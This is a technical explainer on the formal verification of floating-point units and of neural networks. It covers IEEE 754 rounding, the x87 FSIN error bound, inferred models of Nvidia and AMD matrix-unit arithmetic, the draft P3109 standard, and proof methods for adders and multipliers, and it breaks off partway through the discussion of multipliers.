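# Formal verification of floating-point hardware and of neural networks: what guarantees are achievable

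## What does it mean to verify a circuit or a neural network formally?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification on every input the specification covers. Chip makers routinely apply it to a processor's floating-point unit (FPU), which computes with fractional and very large or small numbers. The practice grew after an error in the division instruction of early Pentium processors. Intel set aside about 475 million dollars for the error, according to *Floating-Point Verification* (Harrison, 2007). More recently, researchers have applied the same kind of proof to trained neural networks.

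Formal verification is older than its use on circuits or neural networks. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces it to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small factorial program always stops and produces the factorial of its input. Turing broke the program into single instructions, proved a lemma about each one, and combined the lemmas into a proof about the whole program. Proofs of programs and many proofs about neural networks still follow that pattern.

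### The form of the claim

Take a mathematical model $M$ of the circuit or network, a condition $P$ on its inputs (the precondition) and a condition $Q$ on its outputs (the postcondition). The claim to prove is:

$$\text{for every input } x, \text{ if } P(x) \text{ holds, then } Q(M(x)) \text{ holds.}$$

$Q$ may also refer to $x$. For an adder, $P$ could require that $x$ be a pair of ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers, and $Q$ that the output be their exact sum, rounded once. For an image classifier, $P$ could admit every picture that differs only slightly from a given photograph of a dog, and $Q$ could require the label "dog". Researchers call this property local robustness. The notation comes from program verification. Tony Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* set out axioms and rules of inference for proving properties of programs, and a precondition, a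 program and a postcondition written together are still called a Hoare triple.

Albarghouthi gives a trivial example, a program that adds 1 to its input $x$. The precondition $P$ is $x \leq 0.1$, and the postcondition $Q$ is that the result is at most 1. The claim that every input satisfying $P$ gives a result satisfying $Q$ is false, because $x = 0.1$ gives 1.1. Such an input is called a counterexample, and a single one refutes the claim.

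Automatic tools usually look for a counterexample to the claim, and they prove the claim if they can establish that none exists. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) defines network verification as this search, with the negation of the desired property as the postcondition. The yearly contest for network verifiers follows the same convention. Each problem consists of a network, a time limit and a file that describes what a counterexample would look like (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

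### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. It has a sign, a string of significant digits (the significand) and an exponent that says where the point goes. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, define the set precisely. In base 2 it contains the real numbers of the form

$$x = m \cdot 2^{\,e-p+1},$$

where $m$ and $e$ are integers, $|m| \leq 2^p - 1$, and $e$ lies between two fixed limits. The number $p$ is the precision in bits. The 32-bit format, binary32, has $p = 24$ and exponents from −126 to 127. The 64-bit format, binary64, has $p = 53$ and exponents from −1022 to 1023. In memory a binary32 number takes one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the significand. The 24th bit is free: except in numbers very close to zero it is always 1, so the format does not store it. A few bit patterns stand for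 the infinities and for NaN ("not a number", the result of an operation such as 0/0).

Floating-point numbers are unevenly spaced. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring binary32 numbers are $2^{-23}$ apart, and the gap doubles at each higher power of two. The gap at a given size is called one unit in the last place, or ulp. From $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ up to $2^{25}$ the gap is 2, so binary32 cannot represent 16,777,217.

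The exact sum or product of two floating-point numbers usually falls into one of these gaps, so the hardware has to round it. The usual rule is to pick the nearest floating-point number, or the one with even $m$ if two are equally near. An operation is correctly rounded if it always returns the exact result rounded once.

Even when every floating-point operation is correctly rounded, a chain of operations can give an inexact result that depends on their order. An example is $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ in binary32. From left to right, the first step has the exact result 16,777,217, which is halfway between the representable numbers 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The tie rounds to 16,777,216, and subtracting $2^{24}$ leaves 0. Computing $2^{24} - 2^{24}$ first and then adding 1 gives 1. Neural networks consist largely of long sums, and because floating-point addition is not associative, these sums have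 no definite value until someone fixes the order of the additions.

### ReLU networks

The networks that verification papers treat most often alternate two operations. A layer receives a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and computes several weighted sums

$$z_i = w_{i1}x_1 + \dots + w_{in}x_n + b_i,$$

then replaces each $z_i$ by $\max(0, z_i)$. This second operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The results go into the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. In a classifier the last layer yields one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

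The smallest example in Albarghouthi's book has one input and computes $\max(0, 2x+1)$, which is flat up to $x = -\tfrac{1}{2}$ and then rises in a straight line. Two ReLUs can make a corner with two sloping sides, since $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x) = |x|$. A large ReLU network also computes a function made of linear pieces, but in many dimensions, and the pieces meet where the input $z_i$ to some ReLU changes sign.

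The weights of a neural network come from training, not from an engineer's choices. Training adjusts them repeatedly so that the network makes fewer errors on a collection of examples. A network that reads handwritten digits from greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so if its first layer computes 100 sums, that layer alone has 78,400 weights. The designer of a division circuit has a plan in which every step preserves some relation between the partial quotient and the remainder, and a proof can follow that plan step by step. A trained network has no such plan, so a proof has to start from the weights themselves.

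A neural network is easier to verify than a processor in one respect. Albarghouthi points out that a network's computation has no open-ended loops, so the data pass through a number of steps known in advance. A processor has registers, so what it does next depends on earlier clock cycles.

### Why testing cannot settle the claim

A pair of binary64 operands has $2^{128}$ possible bit patterns. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about $10^{22}$ years. Harrison (2012), in *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic at Intel*, puts the number of input pairs for an adder at $2^{160}$, which corresponds to 80-bit operands, and adds that a complex processor has far more possible internal states than that.

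The number of possible inputs is even larger for images. With 256 grey levels per pixel, there are $256^{784}$ different 28 by 28 pictures, or roughly $10^{1888}$. Nearly all of them are meaningless noise, which a precondition can exclude, but too many can still remain to check one by one. If each pixel of one fixed picture may change by at most one grey level, up to $3^{784}$ pictures remain, about $10^{374}$.

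Testing amounts to a proof when it covers every input. An operation with one binary32 operand has only $2^{32}$ inputs, which take about four seconds to test at the same rate. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision* (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to compare thirteen mathematical libraries, checking each result against a computation in higher precision. For a one-input binary32 function, the largest error it reports is therefore the largest possible on the machine and library version tested, with rounding to nearest. For instance, Intel's binary32 arc cosine is never off by more than 0.501 ulp.

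Binary64 has too many inputs to test them all, so its error figures come from a search that samples at random, keeps the intervals with the worst errors and subdivides them. For Intel's arc cosine, the largest error the search found is 0.531 ulp, but an input it did not try may have a larger one. Functions of two binary32 numbers can't be tested exhaustively either, because there are up to $2^{64}$ pairs to try.

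A very large number of successful tests is often good enough, but it can also mislead badly. Harrison gives an example from number theory. The logarithmic integral of $n$ is a well-known estimate of the number of primes up to $n$. Mathematicians had compared the two for values of $n$ up to $10^{10}$ and had never seen the difference change sign, but in 1914 Littlewood proved that it changes sign infinitely often. Harrison also cites Edsger Dijkstra's verdict that program testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

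### The tools of proof

A circuit without memory is a formula over bits, so finding a counterexample means finding a setting of the input bits for which $P$ holds and $Q$ fails. A SAT (satisfiability) solver is a program that either finds such a setting or proves that none exists. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that also contain statements from a mathematical theory, such as linear inequalities between real numbers. ReLU networks need this extension because their weighted sums are linear equations and each ReLU is a choice between two linear cases.

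A binary decision diagram is another way to handle a formula over bits. It stores the formula as a graph in which each node tests one input bit and has one branch for 0 and one for 1, with the formula's value at the end of every path. If all paths test the bits in the same order and the graph has no redundant nodes, each Boolean function has exactly one diagram, so two circuits compute the same function exactly when their diagrams are identical. For some functions, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of bits.

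Hardware engineers build larger methods on top of these. Equivalence checking proves automatically that two designs give the same outputs for all inputs. Typically, one is the fast, intricate design for the chip and the other is a simpler reference model. A sequential variant also works when the two designs store different values in their registers. According to Verification Academy's *Arm*, a vendor page about joint work by Arm and Siemens EDA, the chip industry has adopted this variant most widely for floating-point designs. Model checking proves automatically that every state a design can reach satisfies a property, for instance that a divider never signals "finished" before its result is ready.

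Theorem proving takes more human work than the automatic methods, because a person guides the construction of a proof while a program checks each step against the rules of logic. Arithmetic hardware needs it because operations are naturally specified in terms of real numbers, whereas the automatic methods mostly reason about bits. Harrison's 2007 survey finds bit-level specifications natural for simple adders and multipliers, harder for division and square root, and "quite impractical" for functions such as sine. In general, more expressive methods need more human guidance, and Intel's engineers combine several methods.

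Machine checking is useful because hand-written proofs can be wrong. Harrison's Intel slides cite a 1985 paper by Lamport and Melliar-Smith on synchronising clocks, which contained five lemmas and a main theorem. Three of the lemmas were false and the argument for the theorem was also wrong, although the theorem itself happened to be true.

Soundness and completeness describe how far one can rely on an automatic verifier. A verifier for neural networks returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "holds". It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every property correctly; *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes this as never returning "unknown" and never returning "violated" in error. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Many useful verifiers are sound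 and incomplete. They compute a set that contains every possible output of the network, usually along with some impossible ones. If the whole set satisfies $Q$, the property holds. If part of the set does not, this check cannot settle the property, because the network may be unable to produce the outputs that violate $Q$.

In the verification contest, Kaulen and colleagues give 10 points for a correct result, none for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for an incorrect one. They usually have no independent way to know the right answer. When two tools disagree, the one that returned "violated" has to supply its counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. There is no comparably simple test of "holds", so one has to trust the verifier's reasoning and code.

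### Three questions for any guarantee

Harrison's 2007 survey places formal verification in a chain of four items: the actual requirements, the mathematical specification, the mathematical model and the actual system. A proof shows that the model satisfies the specification. It does not show that the specification captures what people wanted, or that the model matches the actual system. A reader told that a circuit or a network is "verified" therefore needs to know which model, specification and assumptions the proof used.

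The model of a circuit may be the hardware description from which software generates the gates, or only the algorithm in mathematical form. The model of a network may use exact real numbers, or binary32 with a particular order of additions. This choice can change the result. In exact arithmetic $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 1, but in binary32, evaluated from left to right, it is 0. A proof that relies on the exact result gives little assurance about a machine that returns 0, whereas an ordinary test, though limited, runs on the machine itself.

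Turing could specify a factorial exactly, and an engineer can do the same for a rounded sum. Albarghouthi considers exact specification unrealistic for learned tasks, because no one can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or translate English into Hindi correctly. One can still specify some properties that a good network should have and prove those. But a network can satisfy all of them and yet misclassify an ordinary photograph of a cat, which helps explain why he is among those who think specification is harder than verification.

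The assumptions include the precondition, since the proof does not cover inputs outside it, and the correctness of the program that produced or checked the proof. The proof also assumes that the physical hardware behaves as its logical model does. In 1978 some of Intel's memory chips began to suffer spontaneous errors, which Harrison attributes to alpha radiation from their ceramic packaging. The packaging came from a factory downstream of waste from an old uranium mine. A proof about the chips' logic could not have revealed this problem, though Harrison considers such faults rare and well under control.

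## Where does the specification of a floating-point unit come from?

The specification for addition, multiplication, division and square root comes from IEEE 754, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) first published in 1985 and revised in 2008 and 2019. It determines the numerical result of each operation to the last bit. For functions such as sine and exponential, it recommends the same precision but doesn't require it, and chip makers usually promise an error bound instead. The matrix units that do most of the arithmetic in neural networks have no public specification as detailed as IEEE 754, so researchers have had to work out their behaviour by experiment.

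### Compute exactly, then round once

A floating-point unit receives bit patterns and returns a bit pattern. IEEE 754 defines the right output in four steps: decode the operands into real numbers, apply the operation exactly, round once, and encode the rounded number. For an operation $\circ$ and bit patterns $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{result}(a,b) = \text{encode}\big(\text{round}(\text{decode}(a) \circ \text{decode}(b))\big).$$

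The circuit does not have to carry out these steps. It only has to return the same bits as if it had.

Russinoff (2019), in *Formal Verification of Floating-Point RTL with ACL2*, describes a library that states this rule in ACL2, a theorem prover whose logic doubles as a programming language. The library writes every non-zero rational number as

$$x = \text{sgn}(x)\cdot \text{sig}(x)\cdot 2^{\text{expo}(x)}, \qquad 1 \leq \text{sig}(x) < 2,$$

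and calls $x$ $n$-exact if $2^{n-1}\,\text{sig}(x)$ is an integer, which means that $x$ fits into $n$ significant bits. A rounding mode takes $x$ and $n$ and returns an $n$-exact number close to $x$. The simplest mode, rounding toward zero, cuts off everything after the $n$th bit:

$$\text{RTZ}(x,n) = \text{sgn}(x)\,\lfloor 2^{n-1}\,\text{sig}(x) \rfloor\, 2^{\text{expo}(x)-n+1}.$$

Rounding to nearest also depends on the part cut off. Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff (2026), in *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning*, give the rule in a similar form. Let $S = 2^{n-1}\,\text{sig}(x)$ and let $\eta = S - \lfloor S \rfloor$ be its fractional part. Then $S$ rounds to $\lfloor S \rfloor + 1$ if $\eta > \tfrac12$, or if $\eta = \tfrac12$ and $\lfloor S \rfloor$ is odd. Otherwise it rounds to $\lfloor S \rfloor$.

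In binary32, where $n = 24$, the exact sum $1 + 2^{-24}$ gives $S = 2^{23} + \tfrac12$, so it lies halfway between the representable numbers 1 and $1 + 2^{-23}$. Since $\lfloor S \rfloor = 8{,}388{,}608$ is even, the result is 1. The sum $1 + 3 \cdot 2^{-24}$ is also a tie, but $\lfloor S \rfloor = 8{,}388{,}609$ is odd, so the result rounds up to $1 + 2^{-22}$. Rounding toward zero would have given $1 + 2^{-23}$.

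The rule also works when the exact result has infinitely many digits. To round the irrational number $\sqrt{2}$, one only needs to know which side of some midpoint $m$ it lies on, which one can find by comparing 2 with $m^2$. For a quotient $a/b$ with positive $b$, one compares $a$ with $mb$. Both comparisons involve only numbers with finitely many bits.

### Special values, exceptions and the choices of each processor family

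A full specification also has to cover the edges of the number range. The smallest normal positive number in binary32 is $2^{-126}$. The subnormal numbers lie below it, evenly spaced at $2^{-149}$. With them, $1.5 \cdot 2^{-126} - 2^{-126}$ gives $2^{-127}$, whereas a unit that replaces subnormal numbers with zero would return 0 even though the two operands differ. Lemieux and Overton (2026), in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*, recall that the requirement to support subnormal numbers caused more controversy and delay than any other when the standard was new.

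A result too large for the format becomes an infinity under the default rounding mode. Invalid operations return NaN, and any arithmetic on a NaN returns another NaN, so that an invalid step remains visible in later results. The unit also sets flags for five kinds of exception: invalid operation, division by zero, overflow, underflow and an inexact result.

Russinoff finds that the major processor families have largely ignored the standard's recommendations on exceptional cases. They differ in how they detect underflow, how they respond to a subnormal operand, which exception takes precedence, and which NaN they return when both operands are NaNs. His library therefore contains three specifications: one for Intel's original x87 instructions, one for the newer SSE instructions on the same processors, and one for Arm. The Arm specification of fused multiply-add (FMA), which computes $a \times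 b + c$ with a single rounding, is a function that takes the number format, the three operands and the contents of a 32-bit status register, and returns the result and the register's new contents.

These specifications can contain mistakes too. Over more than two decades, Russinoff and others tested them against designs from AMD, Intel and Arm on the same inputs, used them in correctness proofs, and had experts review them. A new processor has to run old programs, so where the standard leaves a choice open, the specification usually records what earlier chips do.

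### Sine, exponential and error bounds

The value of $e^x$ is irrational for every rational $x$ other than 0, so a computer can only approximate it. No simple comparison shows which side of a midpoint the value lies on, as one does for a square root. The computer has to calculate an approximation with a known error bound and, if the midpoint falls within that bound, start again with more digits.

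*What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (David Goldberg, 1991) gives a decimal example. Rounding $e^{1.626}$ to four digits means choosing between 5.083 and 5.084, whose midpoint is 5.0835. Calculated to five digits, the value is 5.0835, and to nine digits it is still 5.08350000. Ten digits are needed to show that the value, 5.083499996…, is below the midpoint and rounds down to 5.083.

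Some number of digits is always enough, but it is hard to know in advance how many. A function of one binary64 number has up to $2^{64}$ inputs. If the bits after the 53rd behave randomly, some result should stay indistinguishable from a midpoint for about 64 further bits. This suggests calculating with about 117 bits, more than twice the precision of the format. But this is a statistical estimate, and a guarantee requires searching for the worst inputs of each function. Vincent Lefèvre and Jean-Michel Muller have done this for common functions in binary64.

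Chip makers and library writers therefore often settle for a weaker specification. A result $r$ is acceptable for the function $f$ at $x$ if

$$|r - f(x)| \leq k \cdot \text{ulp}(f(x))$$

for a stated $k$. Correct rounding corresponds to $k = \tfrac12$, apart from the treatment of ties. With $k$ just below 1, there are often two acceptable results, the neighbours on either side of the true value. Two chips can then both meet the specification and still return different bits.

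A documented bound can also be false. Intel's manuals put the worst-case error of the x87 transcendental instructions, from the Pentium onward, below 1 ulp with rounding to nearest. In 2014 the programmer Bruce Dawson showed in a blog post, *Intel Underestimates Error Bounds by 1.3 quintillion*, that this bound was badly wrong for the sine instruction, FSIN.

The cause is the value of $\pi$ inside the processor. To compute the sine of a number near $\pi$, FSIN first subtracts $\pi$ from it, using a constant with 66 significant bits. This constant is too small by about $4.04 \times 10^{-21}$. For most inputs an error of that size disappears in the final rounding. Near $\pi$, however, the sine is almost equal to the difference between $\pi$ and the input, and this difference is tiny. At the binary64 number closest to $\pi$, the results compare as follows:

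| | Value |
|---|---|
| True sine | $1.2246468 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| FSIN | $1.2246064 \times 10^{-16}$ |

Only the first five digits agree, although binary64 can hold about sixteen, and the error is about 160 billion ulps. The x87 instructions also accept 80-bit numbers, which can lie even closer to $\pi$. For the 80-bit number closest to $\pi$, FSIN is off by 8 percent, or about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ ulps. Inputs near other multiples of $\pi$ cause the same problem.

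Intel later corrected its documentation. The same manuals had already listed the 66-bit constant, so the instruction worked as designed and the published bound was wrong. An attempt to prove the instruction correct could have succeeded against a sine function defined with that constant, but would have failed against the published bound.

### Matrix units

Graphics processors (GPUs) speed up neural networks with units that multiply small matrices in one instruction. Nvidia calls its version tensor cores and introduced them in 2017 with the V100, a GPU of its Volta generation. For each entry of the output matrix, a tensor core computes

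$$d = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_kb_k + c,$$

typically with 16-bit numbers for the $a_i$ and $b_i$ and 32-bit numbers for $c$ and $d$.

Tensor cores add several products at once, and IEEE 754 does not fix the result of such a sum. A chip could instead add the products in a fixed order and apply the IEEE 754 rule to each step, but it would need circuitry to round every intermediate result. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) note in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* that this circuitry may not be justified for AI workloads, which tend to tolerate rounding errors. Nvidia's documentation for programmers states that "the accumulation order, rounding, and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified" (quoted in Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025, *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*).

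Valpey and colleagues set out to recover the missing specification for three generations of Nvidia GPUs: Volta, Turing and Ampere. Earlier researchers had designed test inputs by hand. Valpey and colleagues wrote formulas for the ways the hardware might work and used an SMT solver to find inputs on which two candidate designs give different results. They then ran those inputs on a GPU of each generation, and each output ruled out at least one of the two candidates.

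The first tests covered multiplication. The solver found pairs of 16-bit numbers whose product does not fit into 16 bits, and the hardware computed these products exactly. It can do so because each factor has 11 significant bits, so the product has at most 22, and binary32 holds 24.

Before adding two numbers, Volta's tensor cores shift the smaller one to the right until its digits line up with those of the larger one, and bits that fall off the end are lost. The input $2 - 2^{-40}$ shows how this differs from rounding the exact sum toward zero. Rounding toward zero in binary32 would give $2 - 2^{-23}$, the largest representable number below 2, but the tensor cores returned 2 because the shift discarded all of $2^{-40}$. When all the terms are positive, this truncation looks like rounding toward zero, which helps explain why Fasi and colleagues had concluded from hand-made tests that Volta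 rounds that way.

The solver also helped determine how wide the adder is. Volta and Turing add five terms at once (four products and $c$), and the aligned sum can need three extra bits at the top. Fasi and colleagues had found inputs that use only two. In about 73 seconds, the solver cvc5 found an input that needs the third, and the hardware returned the correct result. The researchers also proved that a fourth bit would never change the result. Ampere adds nine terms and should need four extra bits, but neither cvc5 nor a second solver, Z3, found an input that confirms this within six hours.

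The resulting model for Volta and Turing has five steps:

1. Multiply each pair $a_i b_i$ exactly.
2. Find the largest exponent among the products and $c$.
3. Shift the other numbers right to match it, and discard the bits that fall off.
4. Add everything, in any order, without adjusting the intermediate sums.
5. Put the sum into binary32 form and discard the excess bits. If the output is a 16-bit number, round to nearest.

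Ampere differs in taking eight products and keeping one of the bits shifted out in step 3.

Under this model, a single operation can have a large relative error. For example, if the only product is $1 \times 1$ and $c$ is $-(1 - 2^{-24})$, which binary32 represents exactly, the correct result is $2^{-24}$, with no rounding needed. On Volta, step 3 shifts $c$ by one place and loses its last bit, so the model returns $2^{-23}$, twice the correct value.

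In other cases the design improves accuracy, for example when adding $2^{-24}$ four times to $1 - 2^{-24}$. If the unit put each intermediate sum into standard form, the first addition would give 1, and truncation would then remove each of the remaining terms. Tensor cores keep the low bits until the end and return $1 + 2^{-23}$, which is only $2^{-24}$ below the exact sum.

Valpey and colleagues used this effect to compare two published methods for getting nearly 32-bit accuracy out of 16-bit tensor cores. The newer method does part of the addition outside the tensor cores to round better, and it is usually more accurate. In less than five minutes, the solver found a case where the older method returns the exact answer, $1 + 2^{-23}$, but the newer one returns 1.

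### How far to trust an inferred model

Khattak and Mikaitis tested models of this kind against eleven types of Nvidia GPU. They used targeted inputs to build a model, compared it with the hardware on up to ten million random inputs, and revised it whenever the two disagreed. The comparison exposed a detail of the V100 that earlier models had missed. Suppose $c = 0$, one product is 2.25, and two others are each $2^{-23}$. The V100 returns 2.25 if the first product is computed as $1 \times 2.25$, but $2.25 + 2^{-22}$ if it is computed as $1.5 \times 1.5$.

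This happens because the tensor core postpones putting products into standard form. The significand of a product can be as large as 4, and standard form requires it to be below 2. Since that adjustment comes later, $1.5 \times 1.5$ keeps a smaller exponent than $1 \times 2.25$, and alignment preserves one more low bit. The algorithm that Valpey and colleagues published puts products into standard form first, so it gives 2.25 in both cases. Their solver could only distinguish between designs that someone had written down, which did not include this one.

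Random testing can find a feature that nobody thought of, but ten million trials cover only a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{77}$ possible inputs for sixteen products of 8-bit numbers, even leaving out $c$. Khattak and Mikaitis learned of another discrepancy, in the handling of extremely small products, from a user's report on GitHub.

Their models also show how much the arithmetic differs between GPUs. For binary32 results, the table gives the number of products added at once and the number of bits kept after the binary point during alignment.

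| GPU | 16-bit inputs: products | 16-bit inputs: bits kept | 8-bit inputs: products | 8-bit inputs: bits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | – | – |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | – | – |
| L40S | 8 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| H100 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

Even on one chip, the result can depend on the instruction. The B200's newest matrix instruction produces the behaviour in the last two columns. An older instruction for the same 8-bit inputs converts them to 16 bits and adds them in two interleaved groups.

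AMD has changed its design even more. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) models three successive generations of AMD's data-centre GPUs. The first, CDNA 1, in effect adds all the terms exactly and rounds once. CDNA 2 adds them in pairs, and CDNA 3 aligns them to a common exponent, with a separate grouping for 8-bit inputs.

Other work from 2026 partly supports the Nvidia models. *Hawkeye* (2026) also infers from hand-built tests that tensor cores truncate during alignment. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, assume instead that each instruction adds its products exactly and rounds once, and report that all their measurements agree with this. The two accounts predict different results for some inputs. For one product equal to 1 and eight equal to $2^{-26}$ on an H100, exact addition gives $1 + 2^{-23}$, while the model of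 Khattak and Mikaitis drops the eight small products and gives 1. The agreement that Yang and colleagues report may be weak evidence for exact addition, because their main result is a program that matches Nvidia's matrix library bit for bit. Both programs run on the same tensor cores, so any truncation would affect them equally.

An inferred model also lacks the authority of a standard. A chip whose division results differ from IEEE 754 is wrong, as Intel had to accept with the Pentium, but when a tensor core differs from an inferred model, the researchers correct the model. Nvidia has not promised to keep the behaviour either. Valpey and colleagues found that one matrix instruction uses the tensor cores on Volta but runs on the ordinary floating-point units on Ampere, with quite different rounding.

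### A draft standard for machine learning

IEEE is preparing a standard, P3109, for the short number formats used in machine learning. Its standards association authorised the project in February 2023. On IEEE's *P3109* page, the working group argues for the standard on the grounds that machine-learning systems are often built into safety-critical ones, and that inconsistent assumptions make machine-learning hardware and software hard to combine. The group has submitted its draft for formal approval, and Lemieux and Overton, both members, expect the standard in 2027.

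P3109 defines a family of formats. The user chooses the total number of bits, the precision, whether the numbers have a sign, and whether infinities exist. In one 4-bit format the positive values are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, and the remaining bit patterns represent zero, the corresponding negative values and a single NaN. P3109 has no negative zero because a short format has few patterns to spare. Without a signed zero, the sign of $1/0$ would be ambiguous, so P3109 defines it as NaN, whereas in IEEE 754 it is infinite.

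Each operation is again an exact calculation followed by a single rounding, with an explicit choice of what happens to results outside the range. The draft also includes stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. It specifies this exactly by treating the random bits as an extra input, so the same operands and random bits always give the same result.

The group wrote the definitions in a formal language that a computer can execute, and a program generates the text of the standard from them. Fitzgibbon and colleagues report roughly 500 theorems about these definitions, including one that division gives a defined result for every combination of inputs and formats. Chip designers can also run the definitions to produce test cases with the correct answers.

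The draft still contained errors after machine checking. *FLoPS* (Chang, Park and Lim, 2026) rebuilt the specification in another theorem prover, Lean, and found several mistakes, which the working group then fixed. It also shows why familiar rules need care at very low precision. Rounding ties to the even significand does not work in a format with one significant bit, because every significand is odd. P3109 uses the exponent to break ties in such formats.

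For functions like the exponential, P3109 defines the correctly rounded result and lets a manufacturer offer an approximation with a declared bound $\kappa$. The returned result may be at most $\kappa$ representable values away from the correct one, so $\kappa = 0$ means correct rounding. For a function of one 8-bit input, anyone can check the bound by trying all 256 inputs.

The draft also requires a correctly rounded FMA that multiplies 8-bit or 4-bit numbers and adds the product to a wider number. Volta's method of addition would not satisfy this rule. In the example above, the correct result is $2^{-24}$ and the returned result is $2^{-23}$, which are $2^{23}$ representable values apart in binary32. A manufacturer that offered such a unit as an approximation would therefore have to declare a $\kappa$ of at least 8,388,608.

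P3109 also has an established competitor. In 2023, AMD, Arm, Google, Intel, Meta and Nvidia agreed on two 8-bit formats through the Open Compute Project, an industry group, and recent hardware uses them. Lemieux and Overton leave open which formats will prevail. Khattak and Mikaitis point out that the Open Compute Project standardised the formats but not the arithmetic, so two chips that use these formats can get different results when multiplying the same matrices.

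## How is a floating-point unit proved correct?

No single tool can prove a whole floating-point unit correct, so engineers verify each operation separately. Automatic solvers handle addition well but usually fail on full-size multipliers, where algebraic rules for adding bits work better. To prove division correct, engineers need an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Fused multiply-add combines a multiplier with an adder, and its proof requires several methods. The logic that schedules instructions needs its own proof.

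### Addition

A floating-point adder aligns its operands by shifting the significand of the smaller operand to the right, as a tensor core does. It then adds or subtracts the significands, normalizes the result and rounds it.

One way to prove such a circuit correct is symbolic simulation, which puts a variable on each input wire instead of the 0 or 1 used in ordinary simulation. The gates then combine formulas instead of bits, so an AND gate with inputs $a$ and $b$ outputs the formula "$a$ and $b$". Every output bit becomes a formula in the input bits, so a single run covers all inputs. The verifier derives formulas from the specification in the same way and checks that the two sets are equivalent.

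If the verifier stores the formulas as binary decision diagrams, the size of the diagrams depends on the order in which they test the input bits. For the sum of two $n$-bit integers $a$ and $b$, a diagram that tests the bits in pairs, $a_0, b_0, a_1, b_1$ and so on, stays small because it only has to record the carry from one pair to the next. If it instead tests all of $a$ before any of $b$, it has to record the whole value of $a$, which can take about $2^n$ nodes. *PolyAdd* (2020) proves for three common adder designs that, with a good order, the computation needed for the whole simulation grows only polynomially with the number of bits.

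In floating-point addition, which bits pair up depends on the difference between the exponents. If the exponents are equal, bit 5 of one significand lines up with bit 5 of the other, but if they differ by three, it lines up with bit 8. No single ordering of the bits suits every shift. *Bit-Blasting ACL2 Theorems* (2011) describes the standard remedy of splitting the problem by exponent difference and giving each case its own ordering. In binary32, only differences up to about 25 need separate cases, because beyond that the significands no longer overlap and the smaller number affects only the rounding. The tool also has to prove that the cases together cover every input, since a missed case could contain a bug.

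SAT solvers work without a fixed order, but the same split helps them too, because once the exponent difference is a constant, the circuit that shifts by a variable amount reduces to plain wires.

Other splits work too. Pouarz and Agrawal, in *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking*, compared Arm's processor designs with Arm's C++ model. They checked the binary32 adder in 40 minutes without a split. For binary64, they sorted each operand into one of three groups (normal; subnormal; or zero, infinity and NaN) and checked the nine combinations separately, in about five hours. Subnormal numbers tend to take the longest to check. *Equivalence Checking a Floating-point Unit against a High-level C Model (Extended Version)* (2016) attributes this to the larger number of paths the computation can take for them.

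A model checker can do the same job. *Formal that "Floats" High* (2025) uses one to compare an open-source adder with a reference design in the same hardware language. The adder has no registers, so the checker has no sequences of states to explore.

### Multiplication

Splitting by exponent doesn't help with a multiplier, because the hard part is multiplying the significands. Each bit of the product depends on many pairs $a_i b_j$, and each bit of $a$ is multiplied by every bit of $b$, so no order of the input bits keeps all the pairs close together. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that, whatever the order, the binary decision diagram for a middle bit of the product grows exponentially with the width of the operands.

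SAT solvers also struggle with multipliers. To prove two circuits equivalent, a solver has to show that no input makes their outputs differ. This is often quick if the circuits share many internal values, because the solver can match those first and work towards the outputs. Two multipliers that add the same terms in different orders share few internal values. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the solvers Z3 and cvc5 and an automatic procedure in the theorem prover Lean all stalled on binary32 multiplication, where each significand has 24 bits.

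The way multipliers are built suggests a better approach. As in multiplication by hand, the circuit first produces a row of digits, called a partial product, for each digit of one operand. Many designs use Booth recoding, which roughly halves the number of rows by taking that operand's bits two at a time. A tree of small adders then reduces the rows to two, and an ordinary adder adds those two.

The tree consists mostly of 3:2 compressors, which turn three numbers into two without passing carries along. For inputs $x$, $y$ and $z$, each bit of the output $s$ is 1 if an odd number of the three input bits are 1, and each bit of $c$ is 1 if at least two are. Then

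$$s + 2c = x + y + z.$$

For $x = 5$, $y = 6$ and $z = 7$, the compressor returns $s = 4$ and $c = 7$, and $s + 2c = 4 + 14 = 18$, which is the sum of the three inputs.

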